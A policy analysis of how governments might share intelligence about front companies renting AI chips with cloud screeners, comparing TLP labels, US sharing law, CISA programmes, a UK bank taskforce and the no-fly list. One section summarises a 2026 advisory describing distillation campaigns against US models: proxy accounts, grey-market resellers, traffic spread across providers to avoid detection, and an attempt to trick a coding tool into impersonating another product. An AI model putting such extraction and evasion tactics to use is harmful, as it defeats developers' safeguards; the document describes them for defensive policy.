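
The label matters a good deal in the trading company case. Under RED, the screener is in almost the same position as the cleared employee, unable to explain her decision to her manager. AMBER+STRICT lets her tell her manager, which is enough for one provider to refuse one order. She would need GREEN to warn the other four providers in the five-cloud scheme. Ordinary AMBER also allows sharing with clients, which is awkward for a cloud company because its clients are the people it is screening.

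GREEN looks like the best choice for most warnings about front companies, but it depends on trusting the recipients, because the labels are a convention with no criminal law behind them. A salesperson who forwards a GREEN warning to the customer it concerns might lose his job, and the agency might leave his employer off the next mailing. Such leaks become more likely as the community grows, and a community that includes every neocloud is large.

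Anyone can read a warning marked TLP:CLEAR, including the barred firm. US agencies reserve that label for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse", according to the cover of *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), from the FBI, CISA, NSA and partner agencies. A front company is cheap to replace, so the firm may register another. Its bank accounts and paid shareholders are harder to replace, but agencies are less willing to publish those.

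### What the 2015 sharing act orders and protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense to write procedures for sharing cyber threat information promptly. The procedures must cover classified indicators for companies with cleared staff, indicators that agencies can declassify, and unclassified indicators for everyone else. They must also cover warnings to organisations under threat, and advice on good practice that takes account of small businesses.

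These duties leave agencies some discretion. Congress required the procedures to be consistent with protecting classified information and sources and methods, so an agency can still refuse to write a tearline it considers too risky. A provider has no right to demand a particular report.

The protections for companies are firmer. Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving indicators as the act allows, or for monitoring its own systems for threats. Competitors may exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law. Information a company gives the government is exempt from public-records requests. In return, the company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat before sharing.

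All of this depends on how the act defines a cyber threat indicator, which is information necessary to describe or identify one of several things, including hostile probing of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely ..." the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it.

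The statement "This company is a front renting AI chips" does not fit that definition well. The problem is the same as with the DHS clearance programme, because the trading company does not attack the provider. It harms US export policy, which the definition does not mention.

The act defines security controls as those that protect systems and data from unauthorised harm. A provider checks ownership mainly to comply with export and sanctions law, so a lawyer would struggle to argue that its identity check is a security control and that false ownership papers defeat it. She could also argue that the firm obtained access by deceit, so all its use is unauthorised. But she would still have to show that the use might damage the provider's system or data, and training a model on rented chips damages neither.

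The answer depends on what the customer does. If the barred firm rents servers to break into other companies' networks, its account details describe a cybersecurity threat. Distillation is less clear. Extracting a model's abilities through fraudulent accounts arguably attacks the confidentiality of information on the developer's system, but the act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would "absolutely" like Congress to add terms for things like distillation attacks.

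The act fits the trading company case poorly, but an agency can still send a tearline because it doesn't need the act to publish unclassified information. The poor fit matters more when providers want to share information with one another. A provider that identifies the front and wants to warn four competitors cannot safely rely on the act's protection from antitrust claims. AI developers have had a similar problem. A Just Security article cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that developers were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The Just Security article argues that narrow exchanges would probably survive a legal challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will restrict them until the government issues guidance.

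Even where the definition fits, the act expressly protects monitoring and sharing, but not a provider's decision to refuse a customer. A provider that refuses a customer because of a mistaken tearline has to rely on its contract terms if the customer sues.

### A law on short extensions

Congress passed the act with a ten-year limit, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. A stopgap funding law revived it that November, and Congress has since kept it in force with short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. That month, another funding bill moved the date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The protections will end on that day unless Congress extends them again.

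A longer renewal has support in both parties. According to Roll Call, the obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee and wants any long extension to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to bypass him by adding an extension through 2035 to the annual defence bill.

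The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had seen little change in how companies share, though he thought it might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That is a bigger problem for neoclouds than for Amazon or Microsoft, which set up their sharing arrangements years ago. But because the act covers front companies poorly, another lapse would harm customer screening less than it would harm ordinary cyber defence.

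### The machine feed

The act also led to Automated Indicator Sharing, a feed run by CISA that could, in principle, deliver indicators to every provider within minutes. Participants' computers read the feed directly. A participant that spots a hostile internet address submits it in a standard format called STIX, and the feed passes it on to the others, normally without naming the company that found it. A small provider can connect for free and have its software check each new address against its own logs.

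*Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing*, a commentary from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes the case for this approach. It reports that the feed has more than 200 participants outside the federal government and shares millions of unclassified indicators a year. It argues that the legal protections have encouraged small and medium-sized businesses to take part. It also credits the feed with helping the response to major intrusions such as SolarWinds, the 2020 compromise of widely used network software, but gives no details. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion and published the signs to look for.

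In September 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that the number of indicators passing through CISA's feed had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants had dropped by more than half. Much of the fall in indicators occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants who would supply data.

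The decline shows that a feed open to everyone can still depend on very few contributors. A feed of front companies would be more fragile, because cloud providers could contribute little and nearly all the entries would have to come from intelligence agencies. A shortage of resources could also limit the feed. Daniel said CISA was issuing fewer alerts in 2026 and blamed cuts to staff and funding.

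CISA could technically already distribute the trading company's name through its feed, because the STIX format has fields for people and organisations as well as for internet addresses. But CISA built the feed for cyber threat indicators, and the security engineers who receive it look for hostile traffic, so somebody would have to route the entries about customers to the screening team.

### From the April memo to the September advisory

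The US government has come closest to sharing intelligence widely about AI-seeking adversaries in the case of distillation. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum known as NSTM-4 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill US models through large numbers of proxy accounts.

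Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four government commitments: to share information with US AI companies, help them coordinate with one another, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The information to be shared included "the tactics employed and actors involved", which went beyond general advice. But the memo did not name any company, as Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* noted.

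NSTM-4 does little for teams that rent out chips. Kratsios addressed the promise to AI companies, and it is unclear whether that term includes neoclouds. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticised NSTM-4 for ignoring the possibility that the companies behind distillation also rent advanced chips outside China. A company that has collected millions of answers from a US model still needs chips to train its own model on them.

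On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), marked TLP:CLEAR. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had already named three of the six in February. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) stressed that this was an inference, and the agencies offered no direct evidence that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

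The agencies' accusations are detailed. DeepSeek allegedly used US models to generate training data for its R1 and V3 models. The agencies said this made its well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into acting as if it were a MiniMax product. The agencies also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of using US models to improve their own, and listed many of the models each company used.

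They said the companies sent some requests directly to the developers, some through cloud providers that offer the same models, and some through aggregators that strip out information about the user. The companies also bought access from "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a US company blocked one route, the traffic switched automatically to another. The companies spread their requests across many providers so that no single provider saw the whole campaign, much as the invented firm does with its five orders.

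The agencies' three main recommendations to US AI companies were to look for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly worsen the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies had not specified who would organise that sharing or what legal protection the participants would have. Companies therefore still face the same unsettled definitions and antitrust doubts.

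An inconsistency in the advisory shows what readers lose when agencies remove the evidence. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have given the wrong end date, or put two campaigns in one list. A cleared reader could check the underlying reports, but a screener who has only the public text can't tell whether the mistake is trivial.

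### What a cloud screener could match

The advisory reached a wide audience. WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to water utilities, sent it to its members, although few of them are likely targets of distillation. A screener at a small neocloud could read it the day it came out, for free and without asking permission.

She would find less to put into her database, because the agencies' summary and their accounts of what DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax took contain no internet addresses, payment accounts or names of intermediaries. As described in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (SecureWorld and Paganini, 2026), the rest of the advisory adds mainly patterns of behaviour. The main items compare as follows.

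| Item in the advisory | Can a screener match it to a customer record? |
|---|---|
| Names of the six companies | Yes, against customers, owners and payers, if they use those names |
| Groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details | Partly, by comparing the provider's own customers with one another |
| Traffic through proxies and "transfer stations" | Only if the provider already knows which addresses they use |
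| One account in use from many internet addresses | No, this is behaviour that appears after the account opens |
| Use around the clock, or at the maximum from the first day | No, and it is normal for rented chips |
| Usage out of proportion to a subscription | No, this applies to subscriptions for AI models |
| Up to millions of questions on a single topic | No, only a company that handles the questions can see this |

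The names are the only items a screener can simply look up, and even they need care. The agencies gave full legal names for four of the six. Their name for DeepSeek differs from the company names in DeepSeek's own privacy policy, so exact-match software could miss a real DeepSeek account. Z.AI used to be called Zhipu, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List under that name in January 2025. A careful person would resolve either problem quickly, but a small provider may leave the first check to software.

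Similar registration and payment details are the most promising of the other signs. Without any secret information, a provider can search its own records for customers who share a card, an address or a director. That might expose two of the barred firm's front companies if both signed up with the same provider, but not if each used a different one.

Several of the behavioural signs would mislead a team that rents out chips. A person with a chatbot subscription sleeps, so an account in use around the clock is suspicious. But a company that rents 2,000 chips to train a model runs them day and night from the first hour, because it pays for them whether or not it uses them. The invented trading company would look exactly like an honest customer. The signs are more useful to the parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft that sell access to other developers' models, because distillers use cloud providers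 as one route to those models.

Agencies can publish details that companies can match against their own data, if they have such details and are willing to release them. The October advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and partner agencies, about hackers linked to the Chinese government, included indicators in STIX format that companies could download and load into their security software. Hackers leave addresses and files on their victims' machines, and victims often hand them over, so releasing them exposes few secrets. Front companies leave traces in bank records and company registers, but the link between those traces and a barred firm may be known only to an informant.

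Congress could push agencies to publish more names. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify the foreign companies behind distillation and publish a list of them. Officials would also have to identify "fraudulent account network providers", the intermediaries that sell disguised access to US models. Those names would help a cloud screener more than the names of six famous companies, because an intermediary is more likely to place the order. Industry groups have objected to the work the bill would create for cloud providers, and Just Security accepts that the burden is real.

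## The case for standing partnerships between agencies and providers

A tearline gives a screener the trading company's name and a reason for suspicion, but nobody to call about it. Supporters of standing partnerships want agency analysts and provider screeners to know each other already and be able to talk the same day. They argue that screening consists mostly of doubtful cases, and that an analyst drawing up a list of indicators can't predict which question will settle each one, but a screener with the order in front of her can ask it.

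### What a screener and an analyst could tell each other

Suppose the screener puts the order for 2,000 chips on hold and calls her contact. She mentions, without naming anyone, that several other new companies from the same country have asked for smaller clusters this month, which is unusual. The analyst knows from the accountant's reports that one bank account pays for five front companies, but he didn't know that the other four had started placing orders. He now has a good reason to ask the CIA to release the account number that it cut from the tearline. The CIA could still refuse, but giving the number to one screener, who will probably find something with it, is easier to approve than publishing it.

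The analyst also needs information from her. Only the provider knows how often it refuses customers like this one, and therefore how suspicious a refusal would look to the barred firm. If the provider hasn't refused any such customers all year, she and the analyst can agree that she will first ask for the retailers' contracts and a call with the engineers, so that the company fails an ordinary check.

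In a standing partnership, the analyst and the screener can also correct mistakes in the intelligence. If the trading company turns out to have real engineers and retailers, the screener can tell the analyst that she doubts the warning. He can then go back to the source, or withdraw the warning before another provider acts on it.

Conversation probably helps most with vague intelligence about intent. An analyst who knows only that the barred firm wants 10,000 chips before spring may know little about the rental market. The screener could help him work out where to look for the firm by telling him which kinds of provider have that many chips free, and that a buyer in a hurry would probably go through resellers.

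Even in conversation, though, the analyst may tell an uncleared screener only what he could write in a tearline. Talking with screeners helps him choose what to ask the CIA to release, but the CIA still decides. These conversations also take time, so a provider could probably manage them for a few dozen large orders a month, but not for thousands of small accounts.

### How JCDC works

The best-known American partnership of this kind is JCDC. CISA launched it in August 2021 under that year's defence act, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first nine companies to join. In a public description from about 2024, CISA lists three aims: to exchange information continuously, to plan defences before an attack, and to treat companies and agencies as equal partners.

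Much of the daily exchange happens on Slack, a commercial messaging service. Some channels are permanent and serve members from one sector. CISA opens others temporarily to deal with a particular problem, and it can set up smaller ones for sensitive work. For one-way communication, CISA uses email lists and a Homeland Security web portal. Members label what they submit using the Traffic Light Protocol, and CISA works out with the sender who else may see it. Nobody may post classified material on an ordinary Slack channel, so members with clearances have to read it elsewhere.

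JCDC also writes plans, and CISA chooses priorities each year. The 2024 priorities were defending against state-backed hackers, raising basic security standards and anticipating risks from new technology. Work on AI led to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025 after two exercises and consultations with about 150 specialists. The playbook lists the details a company should send CISA after finding an attack on an AI system or a weakness in one, and explains what CISA will do with that information.

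CISA did not design the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) for judging customers. It expects participants to work in jobs such as threat analysis and incident response, so a provider would probably send its network defenders. Congress gave six agencies a place in the JCDC, including the NSA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and CISA names six more that help with particular projects. The Commerce Department, which runs the chip export rules and the Entity List, is in neither group. Members could discuss front companies in the JCDC's Slack channels, but the people who know most about those companies are not there.

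Adding those people would be awkward because JCDC depends on trust. CISA welcomes any critical infrastructure organisation with useful expertise, but it expects members to contribute as well as receive. It limits who takes part in each project to keep discussions confidential, and most projects involve no more than 20 organisations, many of them far fewer. A group of 20 could include the big US cloud companies and the leading neoclouds, which might be enough for an order of 2,000 chips. But it would leave out most resellers and small foreign providers, which a firm can use instead if it splits its order.

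### What JCDC has achieved

CISA's examples of success are mostly about intrusions. In July 2023, hackers were exploiting a flaw in widely used Citrix networking equipment. According to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories*, five member organisations, including Mandiant and IBM's security team, kept reporting what they saw to CISA, which combined the reports, passed them to US and foreign governments and updated its public advisory. In 2021 and 2022, state and local governments worked with CISA and JCDC members against a Chinese hacking campaign. They identified several previously unknown software flaws, and CISA's warnings helped other governments find the same intruders.

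CISA chose these examples itself and does not estimate how much slower the response would have been without JCDC. The examples do suggest that companies will share quickly when they are looking at the same attack. But the useful information came largely from the companies and the victims, who had found traces of the hackers on their machines. In the trading company's case, the information would have to come from an agency with an informant to protect, and the provider would have much less to offer in return.

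One example comes closer to customer screening, because two companies acted against their own users after a government alerted them. In July 2022 JCDC coordinated the response to an intrusion into the network of Albania's national information agency. Its members analysed the malware, and JCDC put Albania in touch with Twitter and Discord, which removed content that the hackers had posted. But the two companies could judge the posts for themselves, whereas a screener can't look up who secretly owns the trading company.

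### JCDC after July 2025

JCDC lost most of its support staff when a contract with the consulting firm ICF expired on 25 July 2025. Three people familiar with the matter described the effects to Cybersecurity Dive, and one said the number of ICF contractors had fallen from more than 100 to 10. JCDC had few federal employees and relied on the contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and keep up its relationships with more than 100 agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any operational impact but declined to describe them.

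Staff turnover is a serious problem for a partnership whose main advantage is that people know each other. A list of indicators can stay online after the staff who compiled it leave, but when a screener's agency contact leaves, she has to start again with someone who doesn't know her or her company.

The rest of CISA was short of people too. In a November 2025 memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, the agency's then acting director put the vacancy rate at about 40 percent across key mission areas and promised more hiring in 2026. Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division and now its acting director, told staff at a meeting to expect cuts. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one attendee recalled him saying some of those present worked in "programs we are going to turn off".

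CISA's new strategy leaves JCDC's future open. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) reports that the 26 October strategy largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles. Its objectives include integrating industry into national cyber defence and coordinating intelligence for critical infrastructure, which a recovered JCDC could help with. But Starks's account doesn't mention JCDC, and CISA is to begin reviewing its core services by 25 December, with changes over the following 180 days. A week after the strategy was published, Andersen sent senior staff a memo telling them to concentrate in the 2027 fiscal year on dangerous links between infrastructure systems, significant cyber threats and systemic vulnerabilities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). It is hard to fit a front company that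 rents chips and pays on time under any of these priorities.

JCDC still exists, with much less support than in early 2025. Its members could in theory extend it to customer screening, but they would be asking an understaffed agency to take on new work during a review of its existing work.

### The NSA's centre

The NSA has run a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center since 2020. It works from unclassified offices outside the agency's secure headquarters, so company staff without clearances can visit. Its main partners are defence contractors, and it offers them free security services and threat intelligence.

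Unlike CISA, the NSA collects intelligence itself, which gives it one clear advantage as a partner. If the NSA learned about the trading company from an intercepted call, the analyst who talks to the provider would belong to the same agency as the officials who decide what to release. A CISA analyst would have to ask another agency. If the intelligence came from the CIA's source, the accountant, the NSA analyst would have to do the same, and the advantage would disappear.

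In 2023 the NSA also set up its Artificial Intelligence Security Center within the collaboration centre, and the new body would help run the three-year sharing pilot in the Senate's intelligence bill. But the collaboration centre's job so far has been to protect contractors and AI systems from attack. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all do business with the Department of War and can work with the centre on that. Most neoclouds have no defence contract, so their screening teams would have no obvious way to work with it.

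### Police and banks in Britain

The best example of a partnership that does judge customers is in banking. Britain's National Crime Agency started the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce with large banks in 2015. Investigators and vetted bank staff meet regularly, and an investigator can present a live case and name the suspects. The bank staff then search their records for those people and companies and report what they find. Other groups within the taskforce study general methods of money laundering and write warnings for the whole industry.

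The same arrangement would work well in the case of the trading company. An official could give the company's name and account number to vetted staff from five cloud providers in one meeting. Each provider would search its own customer records, and by the next meeting they might have found the other four fronts. Nobody would have to publish the account number, and each provider would see only its own records.

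The National Crime Agency credits the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations, which led to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of more than £86 million. Banks identified over 7,400 suspect accounts and began more than 6,000 investigations of their own. The amount seized or frozen is a tiny share of the more than £100 billion that the agency thinks criminals may launder through Britain each year. These totals are the agency's own, and some of the arrests would surely have happened without the taskforce.

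The number of accounts is more encouraging for cloud screening. There were nearly eight suspect accounts for each police investigation, which suggests that banks often find connections that investigators had not given them. A screening team would also want to find connected accounts from a single account number. But these accounts were only suspect, and the totals don't show how many belonged to innocent people.

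The taskforce is easier to run than a cloud version would be, partly because British banks already have a legal duty to look for money laundering and report it, and employ large teams to do this. The police also expect to use much of their evidence in court eventually, whereas an intelligence agency hopes its informant will never appear there and would be more reluctant to share his information at a meeting.

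The legal position of the companies may matter most. Britain's Crime and Courts Act 2013 lets anyone give the National Crime Agency information that helps it do its work without breaching a duty of confidence. In the US, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that sell computing services to the public from volunteering a customer's records to a government agency. The law makes exceptions, such as for emergencies or to protect the provider's own property, and an agency can demand records with a subpoena or a court order. Even so, a US screener can't answer an analyst's questions as freely as a British banker can. In the invented phone call, she could describe a general pattern of orders but probably couldn't identify the customers. The 2015 sharing act lifts this restriction for cyber threat indicators, but information about front companies doesn't fit that category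 well.

An American version could still pass information in one direction, from the agency to the provider. The analyst would name the trading company, the screener would search the provider's records, and the provider would act on what she found without telling the analyst the details. The agency would miss out on much of what makes the taskforce valuable to the police, and might be less willing to take part.

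### CIPAC and its replacement

American agencies also need legal protection to meet privately with companies as a group. A 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, generally requires committees that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) exempted meetings between agencies and councils of infrastructure companies from these rules. The Trump administration ended CIPAC in March 2025. Industry representatives said some sectors then stopped discussing sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

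A former CISA official writes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that JCDC and the NSA's centre continued but did not replace the councils. Companies in a sector had lost their legal means of agreeing on advice and giving it to the government together. The official also admits that the councils' membership could be stagnant and that newcomers faced different barriers in each sector.

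The end of CIPAC made it harder for cloud providers to meet with several agencies and agree on which orders warrant a call from an analyst, who may receive the call, and what the provider should do afterwards. An analyst can still phone one provider about one customer, because that doesn't amount to running an advisory committee.

On 1 July 2026 CISA published the notice that established CIPAC's successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It will last two years, and the department can renew it. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that ANCHOR-CI's meetings, like CIPAC's, are exempt from the 1972 Federal Advisory Committee Act and that intelligence agencies can take part. ANCHOR-CI allows four kinds of council, covering single sectors, threats that cross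 sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. A council of cloud providers would fit the third kind, and CISA could include neoclouds because its director now approves and removes members directly.

The new system lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which had reassured companies that regulators would not use what they shared against them. If a cloud provider admits at a council meeting that it had doubts about the trading company but served it anyway, the admission may help prove that it had "knowledge" under the November export rule. Its lawyers would probably tell its representative to say very little. The exemption from the 1972 law also doesn't protect the records from freedom-of-information requests, though other exemptions cover classified material and trade secrets.

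### New bodies for AI

The White House promised an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Companies in sectors such as water, finance and healthcare already share threat information through centres of this kind. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. It would probably let AI companies share threat information with one another and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators.

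Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Andersen told Nextgov that there was no timeline and described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" (*AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do. The IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, shared that concern and called for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It has an interest in not gaining a rival, but it also has members and procedures that a new centre would take years to build. The plan also depends on the 2015 sharing act, because the administration relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the act makes possible, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

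The White House moved faster on a narrower problem, setting up a group in July 2026 in which leading AI developers and essential services share software flaws found by advanced AI systems. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that President Trump had ordered the group the month before and gave the work to the Treasury, the National Cyber Director, the Department of Defense and the NSA. The group shows that the government can assemble a partnership in weeks when it wants one. But a software flaw is much easier to share than a suspicion about a customer, because everyone who uses the software wants the flaw fixed.

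On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and other groups, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says it will report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

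Clayton and Ferguson are well placed to help with cloud screening. Clayton can declassify material about sources and methods, and Ferguson's commission enforces the antitrust law that limits what providers can tell one another. But so far the task force has discussed how to get information from companies. On 12 November it considered standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) describes a similar discussion about safety incidents. Neither account mentions giving intelligence to the people who screen customers.

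CISA was not part of the White House's AI task force when Trump announced it, and it was still missing a month later. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that its absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. It also means that the agency with the most experience running partnerships is outside the group deciding how the government should deal with AI companies.

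### Sharing between companies, and antitrust law

Companies can also share information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Some of the threat information concerns customers, because distillers and other misusers need accounts. Three members are also the largest US cloud providers. The Forum therefore includes some of the companies that would screen customers, but it has no classified intelligence of its own, and neoclouds that only rent out chips are not members.

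Doubts about antitrust law have held this sharing back. US law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging facts about an attack is usually safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were referring to technical details such as malware signatures. Warning a competitor about a customer is riskier, and agreeing with competitors to refuse that customer is riskier still, because courts can treat such an agreement as a boycott.

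The legal risk comes mainly from honest customers. If five providers share information about a legitimate start-up, wrongly decide that it is a front and all turn it away, it may be unable to rent chips anywhere and would have good reason to sue. The barred firm is unlikely to sue, since a court case could expose who owns the trading company.

A partnership with an agency reduces this risk, because providers don't need to warn one another. An analyst can give the trading company's name to each of the five providers separately, and each can make its own decision and record its own reasons. Ferguson's commission could help by publishing guidance that covers customer screening as well as malware. Without that guidance, the providers' lawyers will probably object to five compliance officers discussing in a shared Slack channel whether to refuse the same customer, even if a government analyst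 takes part.

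## The case for keeping the secret list in government hands

Clearances, tearlines and partnerships all send intelligence to the provider, but the provider could instead send customer details to an agency. It would submit the trading company's name, owners and payment account, and the agency would compare them with its own files and reply with a short answer such as "clear" or "hold". The provider's staff would not need clearances and could not leak the list, because they would never have it.

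### What the agency could check

Keeping the list in government hands is appealing because an agency that does the matching itself can use identifying details without releasing them. The best example is the account number that the agency cut from the tearline, but it could also use a director's phone number from an intercepted call or the lawyer's name in this way.

The agency would also see orders from every provider. If the barred firm split its order among five clouds using five new companies, the agency would see them all paying from one account. The providers would not have to tell one another anything, so the antitrust problem would mostly go away. A small neocloud would get the same check as Amazon, and a screener in Singapore could request it as easily as one in Seattle.

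Some orders will resemble an entry on the list without quite matching it. A cleared analyst could check the details against the full file and decide whether it is a match, but a screener could not do this with only a tearline, the part of an intelligence report cleared for wider release.

### When airlines held the no-fly list

The United States has already moved one secret list back from companies to the government. In the early 1990s, airlines began checking passengers against lists that the FBI compiled and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent out. On 11 September 2001, the FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000.

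The no-fly list grew after the September 11 attacks, but the 9/11 Commission (2004) found that officials were still leaving off people who belonged on it because they worried about sharing intelligence with private firms and foreign countries. The commission recommended that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) take over the matching from the airlines and use the government's larger set of watchlists.

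Supporters of a government-held list can fairly cite this finding, because it shows that the need for secrecy can weaken a list before any company uses it. If an agency knows that 2,000 cloud providers will read its list of front companies, it will include only the names it can most safely disclose.

Secrecy explains only part of the gap in 2001. The FAA's intelligence staff had never received the State Department's list, and the FAA's former head of civil aviation security, Cathal Flynn, testified in January 2004 that he had only just heard of it. Government matching would not have helped with a list the matching agency didn't know about. The same could happen with front companies. The CIA, the NSA and the Commerce Department may each know of some, and no agency is publicly known to merge them into one list.

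The airlines also matched names inconsistently. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2008) reports on interviews with 14 airlines that together carried about 70 percent of domestic passengers in 2005. TSA posted new lists to a secure website, generally every day, and told airlines to look for similar names as well as identical ones, but it did not say how similar. Some airlines compared many variations and some compared none, so one airline could stop a passenger whom another let through. If the list said John Robert Smith, an airline that looked only for exact matches would miss a reservation for J.R. Smith.

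Between 2005 and 2007, TSA recorded several cases in which people on the no-fly list boarded international flights because an airline's matching had failed. TSA inspectors had rarely looked for such failures. GAO reviewed 1,145 watchlist-related inspections from 2007 and found a reference to a name-matching test in only 61. TSA set a minimum standard for matching similar names in April 2008, but by then it considered the standard a stopgap.

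Cloud providers would probably vary at least as much. A Chinese parent company's name can have several English spellings, and a neocloud with two compliance staff will not search for them as thoroughly as Microsoft does.

### How Secure Flight works

Secure Flight moved the matching from airlines to TSA. TSA began work on a predecessor in March 2003, abandoned it in August 2004 because of technical and privacy problems, and started again under the new name. It suspended development in 2006 to rethink the programme. The first airlines switched in January 2009 and the last in November 2010, more than six years after the 9/11 Commission's recommendation.

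Under a 2008 rule, airlines must send TSA each passenger's full name, birth date and sex, and any passport details they have, about 72 hours before departure. A computer scores how closely each passenger resembles each entry on the list. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) explains that TSA chooses how much weight to give a name or a birth date, and how high a score must be to count as a possible match. A threshold of 95 produces fewer possible matches than one of 85. Analysts then review the possible matches by hand and may consult classified files.

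The airline receives one of three answers. "Cleared" means it may issue a boarding pass. "Selectee" means the passenger may fly after a more thorough search. "Passenger inhibited" means it may not issue a pass, at least until the passenger proves that they are not the person on the list. The airline does not learn why. People wrongly stopped can apply to the government for a number to quote when booking, so that the system recognises and clears them.

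Once TSA controlled the matching, it used more intelligence. On 25 December 2009 a man who was not in the terrorist watchlist database tried to blow up an airliner bound for the United States. According to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), TSA responded in April 2010 by adding two new lists built from rules. TSA analysts base the rules on signs in current intelligence that a traveller may be dangerous. The border agency applies the rules to its own travel data and sends TSA a list of the people who match, and TSA searches them more thoroughly. In April 2011 TSA also began matching passengers against every suspected terrorist in the database with a full name and birth date on record.

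The attempted bombing prompted these changes, so Secure Flight was not their only cause. But TSA would be very unlikely to give the rules to dozens of airlines, since anyone who read them would learn how to avoid a search.

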